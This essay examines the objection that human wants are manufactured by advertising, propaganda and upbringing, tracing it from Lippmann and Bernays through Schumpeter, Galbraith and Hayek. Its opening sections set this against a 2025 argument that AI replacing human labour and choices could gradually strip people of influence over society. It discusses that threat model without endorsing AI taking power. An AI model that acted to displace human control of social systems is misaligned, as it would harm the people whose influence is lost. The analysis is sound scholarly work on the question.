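# Manufactured Wants: The Objection That Human Preferences Never Independently Drove Society

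## The claim that human wants drive society, and the objection to it

On a common view, nobody is in charge of modern society, but ordinary people strongly influence how it runs. Shoppers decide what sells, voters decide who governs, and people's beliefs and tastes decide which ideas and songs last. The objection from manufactured wants is that this view reverses cause and effect, because advertising, propaganda and upbringing form people's wants before they shop or vote. Those wants therefore cannot be what drives the economy or the state, according to the objection. The dispute goes back at least to the 1920s, and it has returned because some AI researchers now base a warning on the older view. They warn that if people's wants and work keep society serving them, society could stop doing so once AI takes over their part. If those wants were never people's own, people may have less to lose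 from AI taking over than the warning suggests.

A preference is a person's ranking of options, shown in what she chooses or says she wants, and "want" is the everyday word for the same thing. Textbook economics usually treats preferences as exogenous, or given from outside the system. Preferences are endogenous when the system partly produces the wants that economists use to explain or judge its results. Schooling, habit, class and the example of friends all make preferences endogenous. Manufactured demand is the narrower case in which a seller or other interested party deliberately creates the demand. A taste for the food of one's childhood is endogenous, but usually nobody set out to create it.

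Consumer sovereignty refers to two ideas that usually appear together. The first is that consumers' choices decide what firms produce, and the second is that consumers are the best judges of their own good. Someone can accept the first, which is about causes, and reject the second, which is about welfare. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing them.

### The claim

Jan Kulveit and colleagues put the claim in its current form in January 2025, when they argued for what they call gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in society's functions. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a version for the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the worry to the economy, culture and nation-states.

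Kulveit and colleagues call today's societal systems "fairly aligned", meaning that these systems broadly reward and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences. This alignment isn't guaranteed. People maintain it partly through explicit acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying to, because economies and states rely on human labour and thought. For example, a government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep wage earners healthy and more or less content. Kulveit and colleagues add that this reliance is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI came to do most of the work, both influences would weaken, and what the systems produce could drift away from what people want.

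Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending in the United States at about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and labour's share of the country's income at about 60%. The two figures are linked because wages pay for much of what households buy.

Both are roughly right as recent history, but both have changed over time. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, consumer spending was 67.9% of GDP in 2024. It had been 81.8% in 1932, during the Depression, and stayed close to 60% from 1951 to 1981. Between 1940 and 1944 it fell from 69.3% to 48.4%, as the government turned factories over to the war. Households' share of spending can evidently shrink a lot in four years when another buyer with money and authority wants other things. Labour's share has changed too. The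 Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that workers received 52.8% of output as pay in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947. That measure covers only businesses outside farming, so it does not directly contradict the 60%, and the Bureau does not attribute the low to AI.

The objection starts from the point that people can supply most of the money and work a system runs on without steering it.

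### The objection

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made one of the sharpest statements of the objection, applying it to voters. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy* (1942; 2006 edition), he argued that the typical citizen puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. Groups with their own agendas can therefore shape the will of the people and, within very wide limits, create it. The people's will is then, he wrote, "the product and not the motive power of the political process". He thought these groups used exactly the same methods as commercial advertisers, creating pleasant associations and repeating assertions until people accept them. John Kenneth Galbraith made a parallel case about consumer goods in 1958.

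Put generally, and aimed at the claim about AI, the objection runs like this:

1. People's wants drive a system only if those wants come from outside it.
2. The wants on which people act when they buy, vote and form beliefs come from inside: the economy, the state and the culture produce them through advertising, propaganda and upbringing.
3. So people's wants do not drive these systems. They are one stage in the systems' own working.
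4. So if AI removes those wants from the process, or shapes them to order, people lose no influence that they ever had.

The first premise deserves suspicion, but the second is hard to deny. Nobody is born wanting running shoes or lower tariffs. Defenders of the claim that human wants drive society can point to hunger, cold and loneliness, which no advertiser invented, but those explain only a small part of what people in a rich country buy, and even less of how they vote.

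Sean Ingham's *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (2016) gives the best reason to reject the objection. Ingham defines the people as controlling policy if any policy they collectively wanted would come about. He then imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will, so the banker does whatever the autocrat wants. The autocrat has an adviser who can convince him of anything about a policy's effect on unemployment. The adviser can therefore shape what the autocrat wants, but the policy still goes through if the autocrat wants it and fails if he does not. The adviser manipulates the autocrat, rather than someone else, because the decision is the autocrat's. So a policy can depend on a person's will even when someone else has shaped that will.

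Ingham applies the same point to shopping. Advertisers sometimes manipulate how a consumer spends her income, but her spending still depends on what she wants, and any arrangement that took this control away from her would matter a great deal. Applied to the whole economy, this suggests asking whether firms would have produced something else if people had wanted something else. If so, wants are among the causes of what firms produce, however people came to have them.

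He does not think this settles the worry, so he repairs the objection himself. Suppose the adviser could make the autocrat want any policy the adviser liked. Then the adviser would rule through the autocrat. So for the people to rule, they must control policy and nobody else may control their will. With that as its first premise, the argument is valid again, but the second premise must be much stronger. It must now say that somebody can set people's wants at will, not just that society produces them.

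People can also lose control in a subtler way, without being ruled outright by others. Ingham describes a man who knows nothing about finance and manages his own investments on the word of a self-serving adviser. He controls the portfolio, but he has lost control over when he can retire, which was his reason for caring about the portfolio. Buyers and voters might likewise keep control of the purchase or the policy while losing control of what they wanted it for.

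The numbered argument is about wants, so it also barely affects the half of Kulveit and colleagues' case that rests on reliance on human labour. An employer who cannot run the plant without staff has to pay them enough to turn up, even if advertisers determine everything they buy with the money. Wants and labour are not fully separate, since upbringing and propaganda affect what people will put up with at work. Still, proving that advertisers caused every purchase would not show that firms' and governments' need for people makes no difference.

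### Three versions of the objection

People who raise the objection often mean different things by it, and what counts as evidence depends on which meaning they intend. A woman who buys a pair of running shoes can serve as an example. Schumpeter also used shoes to mark the limits of his own argument.

In the social-origin version, the objection is that her want came from society. Her friends run, her school taught her that exercise is healthy, and the city built a path along the river, all without anyone planning the result. This would defeat the claim only if a want's social origin cancelled its effects, which it clearly does not. A person learns her native language entirely from others, yet what she says in it still affects what happens. If she and enough other people had taken up swimming instead, factories would be making more goggles and fewer shoes.

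This version of the objection would succeed only if wants always shifted to match whatever the system produced, so that people never realistically wanted anything else. Schumpeter did not believe that about shoes. He allowed that producers may have partly shaped the desire for them, but he held that at any given time it is "a genuine want", and a definite one, which long trial has cleared of much of its original irrationality. He thought an economist could treat such wants as data when explaining today's prices, but not as the ultimate data for every kind of analysis, because they are themselves products of the social process. That concession seems right. What people want explains a lot of what firms make over a year, but over a century what firms make also helps explain what people want, so saying that wants "drive" society begins to look too simple.

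The manufacture version adds that sellers create wants on purpose. The shoe company paid for a campaign to persuade her that last year's pair no longer protects her knees, and she believed it. In this version, the claim that human wants drive society fails if sellers can create a want for whatever they choose to sell. Proof that advertising has some effect is far from enough to show that they can. Proof that each seller has power over its own customers is also not enough if rival sellers' efforts cancel out.

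Schumpeter himself doubted that sellers of ordinary goods had such power. He remarked that the prettiest girl in the world will not in the long run keep up the sales of a bad cigarette, and that most housewives insist on the exact article they want. He also warned professors against seeing the work of advertisers in every purchase they would not make themselves. A factory girl's finery may be all she wants, in which case it is rational for her to spend her money on it. Politics worried him far more, because the public cannot try out a war cheaply and at leisure, and finds the results hard to judge afterwards. The manufacture version of the objection could therefore hold for elections even if it fails for ordinary goods.

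Ingham disputes even that. Voters do follow their party's line, but he thinks many do so because they treat it as information about whether a policy fits their outlook. If leaders of a right-wing party suddenly backed a massive expansion of welfare programmes, many supporters would conclude that the party's line was no longer a reliable guide. On this account, leaders can deceive voters only occasionally and in small ways. He adds that where parties really compete, one of them should gain by opposing a policy that has no independent support. He offers this as a plausible conjecture, but it depends on competition and would not apply to a single supplier of news or advice.

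Even if the manufacture version were entirely correct, it would not show that human wants don't drive society, because advertisers and party managers are people too. If they could set everyone else's wants, the wants of a few people would still drive society. That would refute consumer sovereignty and reflect badly on democracy. To rule out human wants altogether, a critic has to add that the sellers have no real choice, because competition will ruin any who stop selling.

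The yardstick version of the objection is about whether satisfying people's wants shows that the economy has served them well, and it makes no claim about causes. Suppose the shoes arrive and she is delighted. If the company created the want, her satisfaction shows only that the company finished what it had started. Kulveit and colleagues grant that culture shapes what people want, but they define alignment as the satisfaction of human preferences. By that definition, a society that taught its members to want whatever it produced would be perfectly aligned.

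Economists writing about AI have begun to spell out what a usable yardstick would need. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) discusses the first theorem of welfare economics, the result that under certain conditions competitive markets reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. One could reply to the yardstick version of the objection that if people care about forming their own wants, an economist can count that as one more want. *Post-AGI Economies* answers that this works when preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation, but that when they are not, someone may also have altered how much people care about forming their own wants.

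*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) goes further and shifts the test from satisfaction to whether people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can revise their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that structure their choices. But someone then has to decide which options are meaningful, and economists turned to preferences to avoid ruling on how others should live.

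The yardstick version defeats the claim outright only if people have no standard except the wants that the system gave them. They do have another standard for running shoes, because blisters count against the shoes whatever the advertising promised. An independent standard is harder to identify for a taste in music, or a belief about what a decent government owes its citizens. In such cases, *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues, culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture, so a gradual shift may never feel like a loss to anyone, and boycotts and elections, which depend on people noticing, will not correct it. This is possible, but too strong as a general rule, since people do turn against wants they know they have, as smokers do when they try to quit.

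The yardstick version also supports the critic's case less than it seems to. If socially produced wants cannot show that present society serves people well, they also cannot show that a society run by AI would serve them equally well. The fourth step of the objection, that people would be losing nothing, requires some measure of loss, and a critic who has rejected wants as that measure needs another one.

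## Propaganda, public opinion and the sovereign consumer, 1920s to 1940s

The phrase "manufacture of consent" dates from 1922, and "consumers' sovereignty" from the early 1930s. The two ideas developed together, although they sound like opposites, and most of the writers who shaped them agreed that society forms people's wants. Even W. H. Hutt, the economist who made consumers' sovereignty a term of economics, thought that people acquire their tastes. These writers disagreed about how far anyone could control the way wants form, and about whether markets and elections were still worth defending if wants came from society.

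### Lippmann and the pictures in people's heads

*Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann, opens with an island where a few English, French and German people lived in 1914, with no telegraph cable and a mail boat every sixty days. They carried on as friends for six weeks after the First World War broke out because they had not heard that their countries were at war. Lippmann thought most people are in much the same position about most public affairs. They rarely see events for themselves, so they act on a picture of the world, which he called a pseudo-environment, but their actions have effects in the real world.

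Anyone who can supply the picture can therefore change what people do. One of Lippmann's examples came from the battle of Verdun in February 1916, when the Germans announced that they had captured Fort Douaumont. French headquarters did not know how this had happened, so the staff made up a battle for the evening bulletin, with failed assaults and very heavy German losses. In fact, some German soldiers had seen an open door and crawled in. Readers of the bulletin believed that French troops had half surrounded the fort.

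The French public presumably wanted to win the war both before and after reading the bulletin. It gave them a false belief about how the war was going, which made them more willing to endure it. The staff had manufactured consent without changing what the public wanted. But Lippmann thought wants could be shaped in the same way. He argued that saying people pursue their interests explains little until someone explains how they came to see their interests as they do.

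Lippmann also saw limits to propaganda, which in the strict sense needs a barrier between the public and the event. People who see something for themselves may misunderstand it, but nobody else can decide how. An army at war can put up such a barrier, though even then soldiers on leave talk. Reaching everyone also takes a lot of resources. The American government's wartime campaign enlisted 75,000 volunteer speakers, who gave more than 755,000 speeches, and Lippmann believed it came close to creating a single national opinion. Nothing like it existed in peacetime, when people compare rival symbols and argue.

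Lippmann discussed the "manufacture of consent" later in the book, in a chapter on leaders and their followers. He argued that officials control access to many of the facts, so every official is to some degree a censor and every leader is to some degree a propagandist. He thought psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved the old art of manufacturing consent, so "the old constants of our thinking have become variables". On this view, public opinion could no longer serve as a fixed starting point for explaining what governments do.

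Still, he did not think leaders could do whatever they liked. He thought they had little to fear from the public as long as they were visibly dealing with some of its grievances, which implies that the grievances limited them. As a remedy, he proposed independent experts who would make distant facts intelligible to decision-makers.

### Dewey's reply

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He acknowledged a debt to him and accepted much of his diagnosis, but was more radical about wants. He argued that people need food, protection and mates by nature, but that most of their other wants depend on what their community habitually puts in front of them, admires and makes available. Athenians, for example, did not want motor cars or Sunday newspapers. In his view, economists who treated such wants as natural were describing the customs of their own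 civilisation. Dewey added that people pursuing their wants also create new customs and institutions, mostly without meaning to, and that these shape later wants.

Dewey thought this undermined a theory that early democrats and economists had used to justify their conclusions, in which each person arrives at the polls or the market with fully formed desires of her own. He did not see it as an argument against popular government. He worried about "hired promoters of opinion", but thought they mostly exploited habits and prejudices they had not created.

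Dewey objected most strongly to the conclusion that experts should govern, which went further than Lippmann's proposal. He argued that experts who set policy would become a class with private interests and lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve. The man who wears the shoe, he wrote, knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He wanted experts to find out the facts and publish them, and the public to judge what those facts meant for its common concerns. He thought nobody could yet tell how well ordinary people would judge, because they had never had a fair chance to do so without secrecy and propaganda.

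That is a good reply to anyone who cites foolish voting under propaganda as proof that voters are fools. But the shoe is a convenient example, since the wearer feels the pinch directly. A tariff can cost a voter money for years without her noticing, and cases like this troubled Lippmann. Dewey's answer was better public inquiry, with findings that people would discuss face to face in local communities. He said little about how such communities could recover in an age of railways and mass production.

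### Bernays defends the practice

Edward Bernays, a New York public relations consultant and nephew of Sigmund Freud, saw a business opportunity in the same facts. His book *Propaganda* (1928) opens by declaring that the conscious manipulation of the public's habits and opinions is an important part of democratic society, and that the people who do it are an "invisible government".

Bernays defended this as a practical necessity. Nobody has time to study every public question or chemically test every soap before buying one, so people let others narrow their choices. Committees of wise men could choose everyone's rulers and clothes, but he said society had preferred open competition between propagandists. His defence works only if there are competitors, and he assumed that there usually were and that both sides of any question would be equally eager to win over the majority.

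Bernays also gave an economic reason why sellers had to create wants. He wrote that demand had created supply a century earlier, but that by the 1920s a single factory might be able to supply a whole continent. Its owners could not afford to wait until the public asked for the product. They had to maintain continuous demand through advertising and propaganda, because only steady sales would make the costly plant profitable. This is the manufacture version of the objection, but Bernays approved of creating wants and sold that service himself.

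He recommended an indirect method. To sell pianos, he would organise an exhibition of music rooms by well-known decorators, invite a famous violinist and a society leader to the opening, and persuade influential architects to include a music room in their plans. A householder with a music room would naturally think of buying a piano, and "It will come to him as his own idea." In another case, velvet manufacturers facing ruin hired a Parisian to persuade leading fashion houses to use velvet and arrange for countesses to wear it. American department stores and newspapers then followed Paris.

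Bernays wrote that the campaign slowly and deliberately created a demand, and that the American velvet industry was soon keeping thousands busy. He gave no sales figures and didn't estimate what would have happened without the campaign. He was also advertising himself, so his more modest remarks, which did nothing for his trade, are easier to believe. He wrote that it is futile to try to sell a basically unsound product. If corset makers wanted to bring back the old-style corset, he would tell them it was impossible, because women had definitely freed themselves from it. He warned that there must always be a wide margin of error because the subject matter is human beings.

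Bernays also acknowledged that clients needed him because governments and corporations depended on public approval, and sometimes had to change their conduct to get it. A company might find that its labour policy was causing resentment, for example, and adopt a more enlightened one for the sake of good will. Such changes would be unnecessary if propagandists could set wants at will.

His boast that propaganda was everywhere depended on a loose definition. He counted four of the eight important stories on one front page of the *New York Times* as propaganda. One of the four reported a State Department statement on China, and another covered a government report on the American standard of living. If nearly every public statement by an interested party counts as propaganda, there will be a lot of it, but that is little evidence of its power.

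### The "torches of freedom" march

The most famous example of Bernays's supposed power came a few months after *Propaganda*, whose first printing is dated November 1928. George Washington Hill, the president of the American Tobacco Company, wanted to end the taboo on women smoking in public. In the usual account, given by the American Historical Association, Bernays consulted a psychoanalyst, who told him that women could see cigarettes as "torches of freedom". He then arranged for ten young women to light up and walk down Fifth Avenue in New York on Easter Sunday 1929. In a telegram, women were invited to take part in the name of the equality of the sexes and to fight "another sex taboo". The telegram was sent under the name of a secretary, Bertha Hunt, rather than that of a tobacco company.

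Bernays later made the march part of his legend. In his 1965 memoir, quoted in American Heritage, he wrote that he had "found a way to help break the taboo". According to History Today's *Edward Bernays*, marketing textbooks went further and credited the march with causing a national debate and prompting emancipated women to smoke in public.

Newspaper coverage from 1929 does not support this account. In *Edward Bernays's 1929 "Torches of Freedom" march*, Vanessa Murphree (2015) confirmed that Bernays had carefully staged the event, but she found the reports far less celebratory than he claimed. She describes the idea that the press fell for it in a significant way as a myth that Bernays himself promoted, and thinks the march was probably never as persuasive as he suggested. History Today notes that some reporters suspected a publicity stunt or wrote that the smokers had attracted little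 attention, while others did present the march as a campaign by emancipated women. None of the reports named Bernays or American Tobacco. Bernays had gained coverage and hidden the sponsor, but this was much less than changing the nation's habits.

Women were already taking up smoking. Their share of cigarettes smoked in the United States rose from 5% in 1923 to 12% in 1929, according to Virginia Ernster's *Mixed Messages for Women* (1985). She adds that these figures may understate how many women smoked, because women smoked fewer cigarettes each than men. According to Sunday Magazine's *Sorority of Smoke on Wheels*, about 6% of women smoked in 1924 and 16% in 1929.

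The numbers are rough. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Marlboro Cigarettes* reproduces a text from about 1926 that puts women's share at about 15% by the middle of that year, higher than Ernster's figure for 1929. The 1929 totals also include nine months after the march, so they cannot rule out a small effect. But the sources agree that women were smoking in significant numbers well before Easter 1929, and the figures for 1923 and 1924 show how much of the later growth a single event would have to explain.

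People at the time had other explanations for women's smoking. A writer named Barnard, whom Ernster quotes, said in 1929 that women war workers had started abroad, while women at home had started as they worked in men's jobs and gained a new independence. The link between cigarettes and modern womanhood that Bernays used was also older than the march. Stanford University's history of tobacco advertising cites a 1919 *Daily Mirror* article whose female author thought most women smoked "merely to be up-to-date".

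None of this shows that advertising as a whole had no effect. The Cancer Letter's *The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society* points out that the manufacturer Lorillard had been using chic pictures of society women since 1919, although most cigarette makers still avoided selling directly to women because they feared a prohibitionist backlash. Advertising may have helped a fashion spread once it had started, but nobody in 1929 had the comparison groups needed to separate the effect of advertising from that of the fashion. Women's new taste for cigarettes clearly came from society, but the evidence that Bernays manufactured it is weak.

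### Knight's objection and Hutt's defence

Economists meanwhile had to decide what formed wants meant for the case for markets. The usual case was that competition is good because it gives people as much as possible of what they want. The American economist Frank Knight attacked it in "The Ethics of Competition" (1923), without needing any invisible government. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

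1. To praise an economic system for satisfying wants, one has to treat those wants as given.
2. But the system does not just respond to wants. It transforms them and in large part creates them.
3. So its efficiency in satisfying the wants that people have at a given moment cannot be the final test of it.
4. A fair judgement must also ask what kinds of wants, and what kinds of people, the system tends to produce.

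This is an early and careful version of the yardstick objection. Knight thought competitive business had helped make rivalry a leading trait of Western character, and he doubted that this was admirable. But he also warned that critics of competition badly underestimated the danger of ending up with something worse.

Knight's point was about how to judge an economy, and he could make it without denying that wants affect what firms produce. He accepted that deciding which wants are better was a question for ethics, and he had no complete answer.

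Hutt took a different approach, based on "consumers' sovereignty". He recalled using the term in an article he circulated in 1931 and believed it first appeared in print in 1934. He was not sure he had coined it, and he mentioned that marketing literature already contained phrases like "the customer is always right". His book *Economists and the Public* (1936) defined consumers as sovereign when they have not handed over to political institutions the power they exercise by demanding goods or refusing to demand them. He later stretched the term to cover any choice between ends. On this account, a worker who takes a more pleasant job at lower pay is consuming the pleasantness. This makes the consumer's power look very wide, partly because the term is defined so broadly.

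Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, are hostile to the doctrine, but they show that Hutt's version was less complacent than many later ones. He compared buying to voting and saw a problem in rich people having far more votes. He therefore wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to give consumers more equal opportunities. The economist Jacob Viner reportedly feared that Hutt's book would give ammunition to the enemies of consumer sovereignty.

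Hutt also believed that people acquire their tastes and act largely from habit, and he doubted that they knew their own best interests. He still defended consumers' sovereignty, because he thought that letting people have what they choose allows those with different aims to live together in peace. This defence does not require that wants arise independently or that satisfying them makes people better off. The term usually combines an idea about who controls production with one about who judges welfare. Hutt relied on the first and largely gave up the second, so Knight's argument does little to weaken his position.

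Fellner and Spash make a better objection, which is that the peace Hutt valued may depend on people accepting the market and not asking about class or how the system works. A society could have that kind of peace because it treats people well or because it has taught them not to expect better, and peace alone does not show which. Hutt could reply that his ideal also requires liberty and fairly equal opportunities. But then his defence depends heavily on those conditions, and a market in which consumers merely spend their money as they please may not meet them.

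### Schumpeter's competition for votes

Joseph Schumpeter brought the arguments about propaganda and markets together in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that political groups manufacture the people's will, but he made an exception for ordinary goods, which buyers can judge by repeated trial. The history of smoking suggests that this exception is narrower than he supposed. A smoker quickly finds out whether she likes the taste of a cigarette, which was Schumpeter's own example. But she cannot learn by repeated trial that smoking causes lung cancer, which takes decades to appear, so in this respect buying cigarettes is more like voting for a war than like buying bread.

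Schumpeter also answered the saying, usually credited to Abraham Lincoln, that nobody can fool all the people all the time. He replied that history is a series of short-run situations, some of which change the course of events permanently. If leaders can take people step by step into something they do not really want, it hardly helps that people see this afterwards. The reply is powerful, but it assumes that people have real wants, so Schumpeter cannot have thought that propaganda created all of their will.

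Schumpeter thought the people's will was too unreliable to be the foundation of democracy. In the older theory, the people decide the issues and choose representatives to carry out their decisions. Schumpeter instead defined democracy as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide by competing for the people's votes. Under this definition, voters choose a government and can later remove it, but they do not decide policy. Parties pass laws to win and keep office, just as firms make goods to earn profits, so the laws and goods the public gets are by-products. Schumpeter quoted a politician who complained that businessmen did not understand that he dealt in votes exactly as they dealt in oil.

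Voters in this theory, like Hutt's consumers, have power because they can accept or refuse what others offer. They have this power wherever their wants came from, as long as there is a real rival to turn to. Schumpeter also allowed for wants that no party had created. He wrote that a group such as the unemployed may want something strongly for decades without any effect, until a political leader turns that want into a political force. The leader then decides when this existing want will count and in what form.

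## Galbraith's dependence effect and the replies to it, 1958 to the 1970s

John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958) contains the best-known version of the objection from manufactured wants. Galbraith, an economist at Harvard, asked why the United States still treated producing more goods as its most urgent task when people already had expensive televisions and clean houses but their schools were poor and their streets filthy. The usual justification was that people want the goods, but Galbraith argued that production itself creates many of these wants, so they cannot justify it. He called this the dependence effect. Frank Knight had made a similar point in 1923, but Galbraith wrote for a wide public and said more about how production creates wants.

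### The circle

Galbraith began with diminishing marginal utility, a principle economists already accepted. The more of a good a person has, the less extra satisfaction she gets from one more unit. A loaf of bread matters less to someone who already has ten. Galbraith thought that additions to a country's total output should likewise matter less as the country grows richer, because people generally buy the more important things first.

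Economists had avoided this conclusion in two ways. They pointed out that richer people buy new kinds of goods rather than more bread, and that a new kind of good might satisfy them as much as the first loaf did. They also held that nobody can compare a person's satisfactions at different times. In Galbraith's example, a man once needed a roof that didn't leak on him and now buys cable television and eccentric loafers. He has changed since then, so economists said they had no common measure to show that the loafers matter less to him than the roof did. Galbraith found this argument contrary to common sense but admitted that he could not disprove it.

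Galbraith tried to show that even wants that feel urgent may be no reason to produce more. He wrote that for a person's wants to be urgent, they must be "original with himself". Above all, the process that satisfies them must not have created them. Anyone who praises production for meeting wants assumes that the wants would exist without it, but if production created them, it only fills a gap that it made.

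Galbraith illustrated this with a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion sometimes for silk shirts, sometimes for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash. There is every reason to find him the goods. But if he bred the demons himself, and his efforts to calm them stir them up, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

In the first half of Galbraith's story, a demon gives a man a passion for orange squash. The passion did not originate with the man, yet Galbraith accepted it as a good reason to make orange squash. He said outright that wants can have bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins and still deserve satisfaction. He objected to the circle in which satisfying wants creates more of them, as when a squirrel runs to keep up with a wheel that its own running turns. His requirement that a person's wants be "original with himself" was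 therefore stricter than his argument needed, which was only that the wants not come from producing the thing wanted.

Galbraith described two ways in which production creates wants. The passive way is emulation. When one family buys a new car, the neighbours want one too, so satisfying one want creates several more. John Maynard Keynes had already observed that people's desire to stand above their neighbours may be insatiable, because the standard rises as everyone consumes more. James Duesenberry, a theorist of consumer behaviour, had added that in a society that prizes a high standard of living, the desire for better goods can drive spending more strongly than the needs those goods are meant to meet.

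The active way is advertising and salesmanship, whose main function, Galbraith argued, is to create new wants. His main evidence was that firms spend heavily on them. He said that a new product needs a campaign and that a rise in output needs a bigger advertising budget. In the 1998 edition he put American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, though he allowed that not all of it went on creating wants. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, the free-market economist Murray Rothbard accused Galbraith of offering "dogmatic assertions" in place of reasoned argument. The complaint is fair on this point, because large budgets show that firms expect advertising to pay, but not whether it creates a want, directs an existing one to a particular brand or tells people where to buy.

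Galbraith's formal conclusion was cautious. He wrote that economists can no longer assume that higher production brings greater welfare in a rich society, because welfare may be the same at either level. Suppose a household wants ten things and has eight, and some years later wants fifteen and has thirteen. It has satisfied five more wants, but two are still unsatisfied. If only the number of unsatisfied wants matters, the household is no better off.

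Shortly afterwards he went much further. He argued that demand for a substantial part of output would not exist if nobody contrived it, so that apart from the contriving, its utility is zero. If that part counts as the latest addition to output, then the marginal utility of total output, leaving aside advertising and salesmanship, is also zero. This means that the extra goods are worth nothing, whereas his more cautious claim was only that nobody can tell from people's wants whether those goods make them better off.

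### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith in the *Southern Economic Journal* with *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). A non sequitur is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, and Hayek accepted the main premise. He wrote that people would not desire any of the amenities of civilisation if they did not live in a society where others provide them. He thought innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it. If a want is unimportant because it is not innate, he argued, then "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important".

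Hayek thought Keynes's contrast between absolute needs and the desire to feel superior left out most of what people want. Some things give people feelings they would never have known without their cultural inheritance, and they can enjoy these things without trying to outdo anyone.

Hayek's main example was literature. Nobody felt a need for novels before anyone had written one. His own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow was not original with him, but he thought it absurd to conclude that it was therefore less important than, for example, the need for education. Schools also try to instil a taste for literature and employ writers to help, so the producers deliberately create the want, as Galbraith said advertisers do. By Galbraith's formula, poetry would be worth nothing to a pupil who loves it only because of her teacher's efforts.

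Hayek also accused Galbraith of using vague words, perhaps on purpose. Saying that wants "depend on" production, or are its "fruits", can mean that what is on sale affects what people want, which Hayek thought was obvious. People without firm habits look at what their neighbours do and at shop displays, catalogues and advertisements, and then choose what they like best. But the same words can suggest that particular producers deliberately determine what particular consumers want. Hayek denied this and thought Galbraith's conclusion depended on it.

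He gave three reasons why producers influence wants without determining them:

- Producers compete. They all try to win over the consumer without coordinating their efforts, so the success of any one of them depends on what the others do.
- The consumer still chooses between all their offers.
- Other people influence her too. Hayek thought that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the much more powerful example of her fellows would soon offset the harm.

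Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could in fact deliberately determine what consumers will want. He added that this was not true and that Galbraith had nowhere made it credible. The literature example is a logical argument that would hold in any economy, but this second part of the reply depends on how much power sellers actually have, which can differ from one market to another.

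Hayek also argued that even if Americans bought some things only to keep up with the Joneses, or sellers persuaded them to waste money, this would not show that they had no important needs left. He recalled a type of European who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance. Such people may have spent unwisely, but nobody would conclude that they had more money than they could use well.

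That is a good reply to anyone who thinks rich countries have produced enough. But Galbraith could partly welcome it, since he too thought people were spending on trivial things while important needs, such as tax-funded schools, went unmet. Hayek thought the book's real aim was to promote public spending on such needs. He read its argument as the latest version of an old socialist one that would justify forcing people to spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

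### What survives of Galbraith's argument

Hayek's literature example refutes the premise that urgent wants must originate with the person, and so does Galbraith's own story of the demons. Galbraith also undermined his own argument when he compared economists to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and does not notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car. The doctor created the need for beds, but the people he hit need them as urgently as anyone does, so a need can be both contrived and urgent. The example does show that nobody should count the filled beds as a benefit of the doctor's driving.

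Hayek's reply does not refute that narrower point. People usually defend teaching poetry by saying that it will enrich pupils' lives, a standard that doesn't depend on whether the pupils want it, as many at first don't. Someone might defend a car or a new breakfast cereal in the same way, but would have to explain what good it does. Economists had tried to avoid such explanations by noting that people wanted the goods. If production created the want, its existence alone is weak evidence that people are better off for having had it and satisfied it.

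The bolder claim, that goods serving contrived wants are worth nothing, is wrong. It would make sense if satisfying a want brought only relief, as it does for the man tormented by Galbraith's demons. Some purchases may be like that, such as a coat that a child needs only because classmates have begun to mock the old one. But a reader who learns to love Trollope gains more from the novels than relief from a craving. Knowing that someone contrived a want does not show whether satisfying it brings anything more than relief.

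Galbraith also held that only people far removed from physical need are open to persuasion, because a hungry man does not have to be told that he needs food. He put this in a footnote to *The Affluent Society* too. *Does Advertising Create Preferences?* (2022) quotes the first edition, where he wrote that sellers can manipulate desire on any appreciable scale only "when such need is not strongly felt". This is plausible for starvation, but Hayek's respectable Europeans went short of food for the sake of their clothes, so people can put social wants first well before they have enough to eat. A weakly felt need can also be important. A woman with high blood pressure, for example, may feel perfectly well and learn only from a doctor that she needs treatment.

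Hayek's restraints on producers have weaknesses too. He noted that once producers have swayed some consumers, the example of those consumers influences the rest. Other people's example can therefore spread a campaign's effect, and Edward Bernays relied on this when he arranged for countesses to wear velvet. It offsets one producer's pressure only if the people around the consumer have been influenced by someone else. Competition also has a limited effect. Rival car makers may cancel out one another's efforts to win a buyer, but none of them tries to persuade her to manage without a car. Galbraith developed this point in his next major book on the subject.

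### The revised sequence

Galbraith's *The New Industrial State* (1967) turned from the value of satisfying wants to who controls purchases. He called the textbook account, in which instructions pass only from the consumer to the market and then to the producer, the accepted sequence. In his alternative, the revised sequence, the producer "reaches forward to control its markets" and manages the behaviour of the people it is supposed to serve.

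Like Bernays in 1928, Galbraith started from the costly plant that only steady sales can pay for. He added that large firms invest in this plant long before they sell anything, so they have to plan, and they avoid price wars because a collapse in prices would wreck their plans. But a steady price is little use if customers may not buy, so the firm also has to manage how much people buy. If General Motors can rely on its sales, it can give its suppliers long-term contracts, and they can plan as well.

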